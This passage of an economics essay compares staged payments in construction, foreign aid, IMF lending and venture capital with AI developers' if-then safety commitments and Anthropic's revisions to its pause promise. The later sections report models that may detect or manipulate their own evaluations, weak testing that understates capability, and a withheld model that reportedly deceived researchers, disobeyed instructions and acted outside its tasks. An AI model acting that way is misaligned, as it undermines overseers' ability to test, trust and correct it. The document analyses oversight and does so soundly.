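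The report relied on what people inside one institution said soon after a crisis, when the missed warnings were obvious. Beim did not compare these examiners with similar ones outside the banks, so the report can't show how much of the deference came from working on site. Even so, the examiners had little to gain by describing their own office as deferential, which makes their accounts more credible.

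Similar complaints continued at a U.S. Senate hearing in November 2014 (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), where a senator said that former employees' accounts suggested a return to "business as usual" at the New York Fed. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner, had secretly recorded colleagues while assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank, but the New York Fed denied this. Bloomberg News later reported that during Donald Trump's first presidency, regulators had dropped a plan to limit banks' influence over them.

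Regulators can try to keep the knowledge and limit the familiarity by rotating examiners. Suppose a visiting examiner notices 50% of serious problems and reports 90% of those, so 45% reach the regulator. An examiner inside the bank notices 60% in the first year and 90% after that, but reports 90% of those in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after. The regulator then learns of 54% of serious problems in the first year, 72% in the second, 63% in the third, 54% in the fourth and 45% in the fifth. With these invented figures, replacing the examiner every two or three years gives the best average, 63%. Yearly replacement gives only 54%, because the examiner is always a newcomer still learning how the bank works.

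The best evidence on rotation comes from lending. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a bank in Argentina that routinely reassigned borrowers to different loan officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news, because admitting a problem harmed an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. The reports improved before the handover, which suggests that regular, predictable rotation can help even if the new person is no stricter than the old one.

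Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule, so their ratings of the same bank can be compared. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed at higher rates where state supervisors were more lenient, so the federal supervisors were probably not just being harsh. The paper found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State and federal supervisors gave different weight to local economic conditions, and some of the gap reflected differences in resources. Alternating between two agencies exposed a difference in standards that rotating staff within either agency would probably have missed.

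Rotation also fails when the replacement has the same reasons to be lenient. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not end false reports, because each plant also chose the next auditor. A bank regulator that appoints the examiners can stagger their rotations, so that an examiner who knows the bank works with one who is new to it.

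## Whether the funder will withhold payment when a condition is missed

Even after an accurate report that a condition was missed, the funder still has to withhold payment. Its threat to do so is credible if the recipient has good reason to expect it to follow through. Usually, this requires that the funder be better off withholding than paying at that point, whatever the contract says.

A correct verdict has no effect on a recipient who expects the money anyway. If the funder always withholds after a failed verification, the recipient works hard only when the added chance of passing times the value of the tranche, (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*b*, exceeds the cost of the work, *c*. If the funder withholds only with probability *h*, the expected benefit falls to *h*(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*b*. In the earlier example, $2 million of work raises the chance of earning a $5 million tranche from 30% to 80%. There *h* has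 to be above 80%, so a funder that forgives more than one failure in five gives the recipient no financial reason to do the work, even if every verdict is correct.

### The half-finished building

Suppose a lender has advanced $7 million for a building that needs $4 million more. The finished building would sell for $8 million, and the unfinished one for $2 million. The borrower has missed a milestone, and the inspector has reported it.

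The lender has already spent $7 million. If it refuses the next draw and sells the site, it recovers $2 million and loses $5 million. If it spends another $4 million to finish the building, it recovers $8 million and loses $3 million. So the lender pays, although it would never have agreed at the start to spend $11 million on a building worth $8 million.

The lender correctly ignores the $7 million, so this is not the sunk cost fallacy, in which people keep spending on a bad project because of what they have already spent. But the borrower can make the same calculation in advance, and a borrower who knows the lender will pay has less reason to control costs.

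The lender's threat to withhold payment is more believable early in the project. If the unfinished building would sell for about $2 million at every stage, the lender gains from stopping whenever the remaining work costs more than $6 million. With a total cost of $11 million, that is true until it has advanced $5 million. An inspection that reveals the overrun after $3 million has been advanced can therefore lead the lender to stop, but after $7 million the lender does better by funding the rest of the work.

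A lender with many borrowers may withhold payment even at a loss. Withholding costs this lender $2 million more than finishing would, so it is worthwhile if the example prevents more than $2 million of overruns on other loans. That depends on other borrowers hearing about the refusal and on the lender staying in business long enough to benefit.

### The soft budget constraint

The economist János Kornai described state-owned firms in socialist economies that ran at a loss because they expected the state to cover it. Their budgets were "soft" because overspending did not lead to bankruptcy. Many explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that budgets can also be soft when a lender cares only about profit.

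In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two. Each period costs the same, and the bank can't tell the projects apart until it has paid for the first. If each period costs $5 million and a finished poor project returns $7 million to the bank, the bank would not knowingly fund a poor project, which costs $10 million in total. But after paying for the first period, it can spend another $5 million to get $7 million, so it continues. An earlier promise to stop is not credible because the bank and the entrepreneur both gain from renegotiating it.

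An entrepreneur with a poor project gains privately from finishing it, through salary or reputation, but loses from starting it if the bank then stops funding it. Such entrepreneurs apply for loans if the bank is sure to continue funding poor projects, but do not apply if it is sure to stop. In the second case, the bank never has to carry out its threat.

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money between two banks, so that the first can't pay for the second period alone. The first bank's supervision makes a poor project more valuable, but the second bank can't observe it and takes part of the proceeds. The first bank therefore supervises less. If this lowers the return on the finished project from $7 million to $4.5 million, a second payment of $5 million is no longer worthwhile. Poor projects stop, and entrepreneurs who foresee this don't start them.

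A funder that makes it harder to continue bad projects may also discourage excellent ones that take a long time. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, capable entrepreneurs choose between a quick, moderately profitable project and a slow, highly profitable one, and there are two possible outcomes. In one, banks are small and entrepreneurs choose quick projects because they can't count on further money. In the other, banks are large and entrepreneurs choose slow projects, whose extra profit more than covers the banks' losses on poor projects.

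### Donors and the people they want to help

A donor that cares about the recipient's people finds it especially hard to withhold payment. If a government misses its targets for rural clinics, cutting its aid hurts patients who had no part in the failure. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people who can count on a generous helper have less reason to help themselves. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list the limited credibility of donors' sanctions as one of the four main constraints on conditional aid.

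Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* models donors who give partly according to the needs of the poor, and governments that anticipate this and so have little incentive to reduce poverty. An earlier version of the paper showed that the usual aid contract breaks down when the time comes to enforce it, and considered tied aid and delegation as remedies. Delegation can help if the deciding agency puts less weight on poverty than the donor does, and so finds it easier to withhold aid.

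Svensson's *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003) offers another explanation, which applies even to donors with little sympathy for the poor. Most donors allocate money to a country first and decide later whether to release it. By then the money has no other use, so withholding it doesn't help anyone else. Staff whose careers depend on disbursing money have a further reason to pay.

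Svensson tested this with data from about 200 structural adjustment programmes, in which governments promised economic reforms in return for loans. The share of the committed money that donors paid out was uncorrelated with whether the government reformed. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, called this evidence preliminary. The result is consistent with both the theory that committed money has no alternative use and the Samaritan's dilemma, but the two problems have different remedies.

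Svensson proposed that donors commit one sum to a group of countries and divide it later according to their relative performance. Suppose a donor sets aside $50 million each for two countries and believes a dollar does 1.5 units of good in a country that reforms and 1 unit in one that doesn't. If only one country reforms, withholding the other's $50 million gives up 50 million units of good and gains nothing. If the two share a pool of $100 million, moving the non-reformer's $50 million to the reformer produces 75 million units instead of 50 million. Both governments therefore know that the donor has a reason to withhold money from a country that doesn't reform.

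Competition also helps the donor interpret a failure. If a fall in coffee prices hurts every country in the group, they may all miss their targets, but the donor can still see which did best. This works less well when a drought hits only one country, because the comparison makes bad luck look like a lack of effort.

The example also shows that a shared pool would fail if the country that didn't reform is so poor that a dollar there still does 2 units of good, because the donor will pay that country anyway. Svensson acknowledged that the recipients might collude and that donors' own managers might resist losing discretion. He answered the objection that competition would make aid unpredictable by saying that it should reduce uncertainty if the recipients face similar shocks. Others might object that competition would be too costly, but a donor can limit the cost by putting only part of its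 money into the pool.

### Waivers at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crises and pays in installments, usually after reviews. If a government misses a binding condition, IMF staff can ask the Executive Board, which represents the member countries, to waive it. Without a waiver, payments stop until the two sides agree on how to resume.

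*Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) examined 668 IMF programmes approved between 1980 and 2009. It found that compliance problems interrupted 371 of them, or 56%, and that 241 of those never resumed. The IMF therefore often stops paying. Some interruptions may have had other causes, since the paper identified them from late or missing reviews, and a change of government can also delay a review.

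Waivers became more common over the same period. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs reported on structural conditions, which require reforms such as selling state-owned companies. The IMF waived as few as 5% of these in the mid-1980s and about 30% in the mid-2000s. For conditions on economic stability, such as budget targets, the share mostly stayed below 5%.

The IMF may waive a condition because it lacks resolve or because the condition was bad. Reinsberg and colleagues argue that many programmes are too demanding from the start. One IMF department drafts the programme, and others add conditions they care about without considering the total burden. They found that programmes with more conditions were more likely to fail, even after accounting for economic shocks and political circumstances. A loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian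 later said everybody recognised the country could not meet them all.

Governments may sign such agreements because they need the money and expect the IMF to waive some conditions later. This makes the remaining conditions less credible, because a government can't easily tell which of the 117 the IMF intends to enforce. A funder may have more influence if it sets five conditions it would enforce instead of fifty it would waive.

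In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study which countries received leniency. When a country missed its targets, the IMF usually suspended payments automatically. The Board then had to approve any resumption, and politics influenced that decision. Economic measures such as falling central bank reserves helped predict suspensions but did little to explain how long they lasted.

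Countries with powerful allies had shorter suspensions. Stone estimated that suspensions lasted almost 24 months for countries receiving the least American aid and under six months for those receiving the most. Membership of the CFA franc zone, a currency union backed by France, shortened a suspension by an estimated 17 months. Stone's explanation is that withholding money from an important country harms the IMF's main shareholders more, while the benefit to the IMF's reputation stays the same.

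If leniency weakens deterrence, favoured countries should also break their conditions more often, and those receiving large amounts of American aid did. A country with no such aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did at the peak of its American aid. Stone's other measures of influence, including membership of the franc zone, showed no clear effect on violations. The evidence that leniency encouraged violations therefore rests mainly on American aid, which might also have affected economic policy in other ways.

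Lenders often defend leniency by arguing that withholding payment could bring down a fragile government. Stone found no sign that countries in good standing with the IMF had fewer coup attempts, but their cabinet governments lasted longer, probably by more than a year. This gives elected governments a strong reason to comply, and friendly donors a strong reason to help those that don't.

The IMF still grants waivers. On 28 May 2026, its Board released about $695 million to Sri Lanka, which, according to The Morning Telegraph, had missed conditions on avoiding new arrears on its foreign debt and on import restrictions. But Hiru News reported that the country had met every quantitative target for the end of 2025 and raised electricity and fuel prices to cover costs, as the IMF had required. Withholding the whole tranche over the two missed conditions would have been a severe penalty. Egypt's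 case for a waiver looks weaker, because the IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026) records its request alongside a stalled plan to sell state assets.

A Board waiver leaves a record, but IMF staff can change non-binding conditions without the Board's approval, and Reinsberg and colleagues found no systematic data on what happened to those conditions. Donors that pay by results can also revise their indicators. If a government enrols 150,000 children instead of 200,000, the donor can lower the target to 150,000 and pay in full. Its accounts will then show that the target was met, so anyone measuring how often a donor withholds money needs the original targets as well as the final ones.

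### Why venture investors walk away

Venture investors abandon companies more readily than donors abandon countries, partly because the investors have other uses for the money. A venture fund raises a fixed sum from its backers under a partnership agreement. Masouros (2009), in *Private Ordering and Corporate Governance*, argues that this agreement acts as a hard budget constraint and makes the fund's threat to stop funding a company credible.

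The lender in the building example spends $4 million to gain $6 million, but it would stop if it had only $4 million left and another project would return $7 million. A venture fund often faces such a choice, because money it spends rescuing a struggling company is no longer available for a successful one. A fund with plenty of unspent cash and few good companies is more like Svensson's donor.

Even so, investors who have promised money in tranches sometimes pay after a missed milestone. Kapen describes founder-friendly deals that allow a 60-day grace period or let the investor pay at the original price if the company is close enough. Waiving a milestone makes sense if the target has become irrelevant. If a company promised to ship a product for hospitals but discovered that clinics were the better market, withholding the tranche would punish the founder for learning something useful. But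 an investor who waives milestones whenever a founder has a plausible story soon has the same problem as the lenient donor.

Fred Wilson, a venture investor, opposes tranches altogether. In AVC's *Milestone Based Investing*, he describes an investor who agrees to buy 25% of a company for $3 million in three equal payments. The second payment follows when the product ships, and the third when the first contracted revenue comes in. Each $1 million buys about 8.3% of the company, which values the company at $12 million. If shipping the product doubles that value to $24 million, the investor's second $1 million buys shares worth $2 million. Wilson calls this an option for the investor to put in more money at the old price after the risk has fallen.

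That description fits best when the investor can refuse to pay even after the company has met the milestone. If the contract obliges the investor to pay, the founder gains some protection too, because the price agreed earlier still applies after a market crash. The founder can also ask for a higher initial price in return for accepting tranches.

Wilson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that young companies change direction, so the parties often choose the wrong milestones. Founders then have to renegotiate or chase the wrong goal to get the money. He recommends smaller, more frequent rounds, each at a new price. Some of his readers replied that constant fundraising distracts founders and leaves them at risk if funding becomes scarce. Wilson answered that existing investors can provide small rounds quickly. This saves time, but it leaves the founder dependent on the investors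 who know the company is short of cash.

### Stopping too early and squeezing the founder

A funder that finds it easy to stop will sometimes stop good projects. *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) estimates that about 40% of American companies that first received venture funding between 2005 and 2015 closed even though continuing would have been worthwhile. It estimates that half of those would have ended in a sale or a stock market listing if their funding had continued. It also estimates that 12% of the companies with money left from their last round should have closed already.

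These figures come from a model, because nobody can observe what a closed company would have achieved. They depend on Parry's assumptions about how investors find companies and how founders hide failure. The closures also resulted from trouble raising new money, and the estimate doesn't show how many followed a missed milestone. Still, the two errors can occur together. Investors who worry that later money won't arrive give companies more at the start, which protects good projects from early closure but also lets bad ones run longer.

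The power to stop funding also lets an investor demand better terms. Other investors take a refusal by the existing investor as a bad sign, so the founder may be unable to raise money elsewhere. Suppose extra effort would cost a founder $1 million and raise the company's value by $4 million. With 40% of the shares, the founder would gain $1.6 million and so makes the effort. If the investor uses a narrowly missed milestone to cut the founder's stake to 20%, the gain falls to $800,000, which is less than the effort costs, so the founder doesn't make it. A net gain of $3 million is lost, and the investor may lose money too.

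*Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication* (Fluck, Garrison and Myers, 2005) studied this problem with a computer model. When one investor controlled both rounds, founders expected it to take advantage of them in the later round, so they worked less. In a wide range of cases, both sides did better if the investor paid everything upfront, even though the founder would then continue some hopeless projects. But if other investors joined the later round on competitive terms, staged payment always did better than paying upfront. The original investor also gained, despite getting a smaller share.

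The results of Fluck and colleagues complicate Admati and Pfleiderer's idea that an existing investor, or insider, has no reason to mislead new investors if it pays the same fraction of the costs as it receives of the payoffs. In Fluck and colleagues' model, a higher share price leaves the founder with a larger stake and so more reason to work. The insider profits from that extra work, so it is tempted to exaggerate the company's value. A modified rule, which makes the insider buy a larger fraction when it reports a higher value, worked in some cases.

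### Making refusal believable

Several devices can make a refusal less costly to the funder or take the decision away from it.

| Device | What it needs to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retainage | A reserve larger than the cost of the unfinished work | The lender releases it early, or the builder runs out of cash |
| Performance bond | A solvent surety and a default that the bond clearly covers | The surety disputes the default while the site stands idle |
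| Completion guarantee | A guarantor with ready money from outside the project | The guarantor's other investments fall at the same time |
| Third party holding the funds | Instructions that funder and recipient can't change by themselves | Both sides want the money released and agree to change them |
| Partial payment | Progress that is measurable and valuable in parts | The partial sum leaves something useless half-built |

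Retainage works best near the end of a job. If the lender holds $1 million and the remaining work would cost $300,000, it can refuse to pay the builder and use part of that money to hire someone else. Earlier in the job, refusing to pay might leave the builder unable to pay wages, and the lender would then have to deal with a halted project.

Under a performance bond, a surety, usually an insurer, promises that if the builder defaults, it will either pay up to a stated limit or arrange for the work to continue. Suppose the builder in the earlier example has $4 million of work left and a replacement would charge $5 million. The surety would cover the extra $1 million, so the lender could dismiss the builder and still have a finished building for $4 million. The builder still has a reason to perform, because the surety normally has the right to recover its loss from the builder. If the bond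 names only the owner, the lender may need to be added as a beneficiary before it can claim.

A performance bond covers failure by the builder, while a completion guarantee can also cover failure by the borrower. The guarantor, often the borrower's parent company or main owner, promises to finish the project at its own expense. In the example, the lender could refuse to provide the extra $4 million and require the guarantor to pay it. The finished building would then sell for $8 million, enough to repay the $7 million loan. But if the guarantor's wealth consists of other unfinished buildings, the downturn that stopped this one may also leave the guarantor unable to pay.

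Putting the money with a third party, such as an escrow agent, protects the recipient against a funder that refuses to pay when the condition is met. It gives less protection against a funder that wants to pay even though the condition was missed. Once the lender in the example prefers to finish the project, it and the borrower can tell the agent to release the money. To prevent this, the contract has to require consent from someone who would lose from the release, or send the money to another recipient when the condition is missed, as Svensson's shared pool does. A promise that its maker can change alone is weaker still. Anthropic, for example, has withdrawn its promise to pause AI development under certain conditions.

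Partial payment makes the penalty small enough for the funder to impose. A government that thinks it has a 10% chance of losing a $20 million tranche if it misses its target expects to lose $2 million by missing it. If it is instead certain to lose $5 million of the tranche, it has a stronger reason to meet the target, and the donor still pays $15 million towards the clinics. Partial payment works for vaccinations or school places, where each additional one has value. It would not help the lender with the half-finished building, since another $2 million might pay for the walls and leave no money for a roof.

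## How an if-then safety commitment differs from a staged payment

An if-then commitment governs what an AI developer may do with its own model, so there is no separate funder who can withhold payment. Once the model reaches a named capability, the developer must have the safeguards ready or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation organisation METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington.

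If-then commitments, like milestone contracts, appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can still agree to them. A confident founder and a doubtful investor can both accept a tranche that depends on future sales. Similarly, people who expect dangerous AI models next year and people who think they will never arrive can agree on what a developer should do if one appears.

### One commitment in full

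Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%, and imagines that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

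Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices make a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would ask one group to make the weapon with the model's help and another to try without it. A developer could instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute. Human experts could also play the part of the model, which would show where novices most need help. The cheapest and most common test asks the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these would probably be a poor adviser, but a good score doesn't prove that its advice would be useful in practice. Developers can therefore leave a margin for error by acting when tests suggest that the model is close to having the capability.

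The safeguards must reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists can obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its restrictions. A dedicated team tests the safeguards against misuse by trying to get round them. The research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the security needed to prevent theft by different kinds of attacker.

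A developer that can't provide these safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, that probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

An if-then safety commitment lets the developer go ahead if the model lacks the dangerous capability *or* the safeguards work. A construction lender pays only if the work is complete *and* the lien waivers are in order. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of missing a failure, independently of the others. A builder who fails both of the lender's conditions has a 4% chance of being paid, because both checks must miss the failure. A developer with a dangerous model and poor safeguards can go ahead if the capability test misses the danger (20%), or if that test finds the danger but the safeguard test wrongly passes (80% of 20%, or 16%). The total is 36%, nine times the builder's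 chance.

### Two tests that err in opposite directions

A builder paid in stages gains by making the building look more finished than it is, whereas a developer with an if-then commitment may gain by making its model look less capable and its safeguards look stronger than they are. A verifier who suspects bias should therefore raise the developer's capability estimate and lower its safeguard estimate.

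A team can make either error without lying, since it will report that it found no dangerous abilities if it makes little effort to draw them out, and that the safeguards held if it makes little effort to defeat them. Anthropic acknowledged a problem of this kind when it reviewed the first year of its own policy. According to its record of policy updates, some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

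The model may also affect the result of its own test, a problem building inspectors don't have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

A developer that writes its own threshold can also revise it as its models approach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In April it specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other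 factors slow it down enough that overall progress doesn't accelerate.

Anthropic said the April and July changes better stated what it had intended, and that may be true. A self-reinforcing acceleration is probably more dangerous than one that other factors offset. But a funder who saw a recipient rewrite a milestone three times in six months would want someone else to approve the wording.

The revised threshold was still hard to apply. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that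 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. When an estimate is that close to two, a small choice of method can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

Developers also have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, since powerful models attract customers and investors. On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Companies selling shares can be sued if they hide serious risks from buyers, which gives them another reason to be frank.

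Which incentive is stronger probably depends on the consequences of crossing the threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that the company gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. By November, crossing the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause, so the admission had less serious consequences for the company. This is consistent with Laffont and Tirole's advice to lower the stakes, though the models had also improved in the meantime. Developers may be more honest about crossing a threshold when the consequences are smaller, but smaller consequences also restrain them less.

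### When nobody reports anything

Under a staged payment, the builder has a reason to get the site inspected, because the lender won't release the money without an inspection. A simple if-then commitment restricts an AI model only if testing finds a dangerous capability, so the developer may prefer a short test or none.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a team has a 30% chance of finding it in each week of testing. The team will miss it 70% of the time after one week, but only about 24% of the time after four. If the developer may release any model in which the team has found nothing, stopping after one week instead of four nearly triples the chance that a dangerous model goes out without safeguards. Under a staged payment, a builder can't get paid sooner by cutting the inspection short, because payment requires the inspector's report.

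This difference comes from how developers write the rule, and they can reverse it. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the relevant thresholds, so a missing test counts against release. Anthropic also promised to publish reports on sabotage risk for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't rely only on its judgement that they were below the threshold. In construction, a missing notice doesn't always favour the payer either. Under British law, a client who doesn't send a builder a payment notice in time can end up owing the full amount the builder claimed.

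Reversing the default helps less when the developer judges its own case. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the decision rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are already risky. A developer that has to make an affirmative case can still accept a weak one. With a staged payment, the lender keeps its money if it receives no inspection report, without having to judge anything.

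### The developer already holds the model

A lender can withhold money by doing nothing, but a developer that withholds a model has to give up the use of something it has already built. Unlike an unpaid tranche, a model still poses some danger when the developer refuses to sell it, because thieves can steal it and the developer's own staff can use it. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI system will be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence how the company trains its successors and what evidence the company sees about their safety.

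Developers sometimes hold back their own products. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

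The cancellation is good evidence that a developer can block its own release without an outside funder. It is weaker evidence about if-then commitments, because the reported problems concerned the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous capability. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. A harder case would be a model that customers love, that has no equivalent already on sale, and that could help somebody build a weapon.

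Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to slow down.

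The delay applies to training, so it reduces the risks of storing and using a model before release. But Amodei described it as a proactive decision, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if a safeguard failed a test the company had named in advance. The delay was also not obviously a sacrifice for shareholders, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may react differently to a delay that lasts a year and lets a competitor take the company's customers.

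Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. That promise is much easier to check than a capability threshold, because an outsider with access to the company's records needs only two dates and a decision about which models count as significantly more powerful.

A developer with a finished model may still need others to supply the chips, electricity or money for the next one, so it is not entirely its own funder. An investor or a cloud company could release these in stages, as a lender does. If it then withheld a stage, it would face the lender's problem with a half-finished building, since a developer that can't complete its next model may be unable to repay what it has already received.

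### Who bears the loss

A construction lender can lose its own money if it accepts a false report, but when a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the damage may fall on people who never bought anything from it.

The difference is greatest for catastrophes. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites an estimate that Covid-19 would reduce world output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. If a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss that large, the expected damage would be $13.8 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss would be at most $1 billion. If the release would add $5 billion to its profits, shareholders would expect to gain even though the expected damage is almost three times the profit.

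Developers do bear a large share of smaller losses. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer can leave or sue. The people who run AI companies also live in the world they might damage, and many say they joined the industry because of the risks. These restraints are real, but they depend on the values of particular people, whereas a lender wants to avoid losing $5 million even if it cares about no one else.

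Outsiders can also lose from too much caution. A model that is never released can't help patients whose treatment it would have improved. In this respect, a release decision is closer to a staged payment in aid than to one in construction, though the outsiders have even less influence than a government has over its donor, and most of them will not know that anyone ran a test.

### Anthropic's pause promise

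Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready. It made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. By early 2026, eleven other companies had similar policies.

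The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception, placed in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The main text still sounded firm, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) continued to describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

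Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new version replaced the pause promise with public safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers must examine. It also separated what the company planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not do alone. Existing protections stayed in place, but security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, which earlier versions had presented as a future commitment, became a recommendation.

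Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence others.

Suppose three developers each create a 2% chance of catastrophe, about 6% in total. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4%. But suppose the other two had relied on its safety research, or had copied its precautions to compete for staff and customers. If losing that research or competitive pressure raises each one's risk to 2.5%, the total is about 5%, and the pause still helps. If it raises each one's risk to more than 3%, the pause increases the total risk. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much its presence lowers its competitors' risk, which nobody has measured. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that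 the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

A pause could also have effects that the calculation leaves out. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that a leading company considered the risks serious, and might have pushed governments or competitors to act. A report that the risk is unacceptable would be unlikely to get the same reaction if the company keeps deploying its models.

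Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. As Williams and Freund summarise his defence, the existing protections had taken a great deal of effort, the highest level of security in RAND's guidelines was not currently achievable, and sufficient regulation did not look likely. This is consistent with his 2024 primer, which warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and suggested escape clauses for a developer whose less careful competitors were about to overtake it.

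Critics complained that Anthropic had let people go on believing the promise was binding. The critics have the stronger case under the 2023 wording, because the original exception would not have covered ordinary competition. Anthropic can fairly answer that the promise was already conditional in the versions in force from October 2024, though someone who read only the summary would not have known. Anthropic broke no contract, because the policy's own procedures allowed it to make amendments. But the change damaged its reputation, which is also what is supposed to make its remaining promises credible.

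Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. Even before February, they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. If they were right, dropping the promise loses less than it seems to. But a promise with even a 20% chance of being kept is worth something when the alternative is a catastrophe, and it gives employees and journalists a standard to hold the company to.

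### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy kept some commitments to delay. An appendix lists three that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
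| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

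Suppose a competitor is three months behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead, and its competitors are not all careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for dropping the general promise. The two promises also don't apply when the situation is uncertain, because both require strong or clear evidence about other companies' secret work. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

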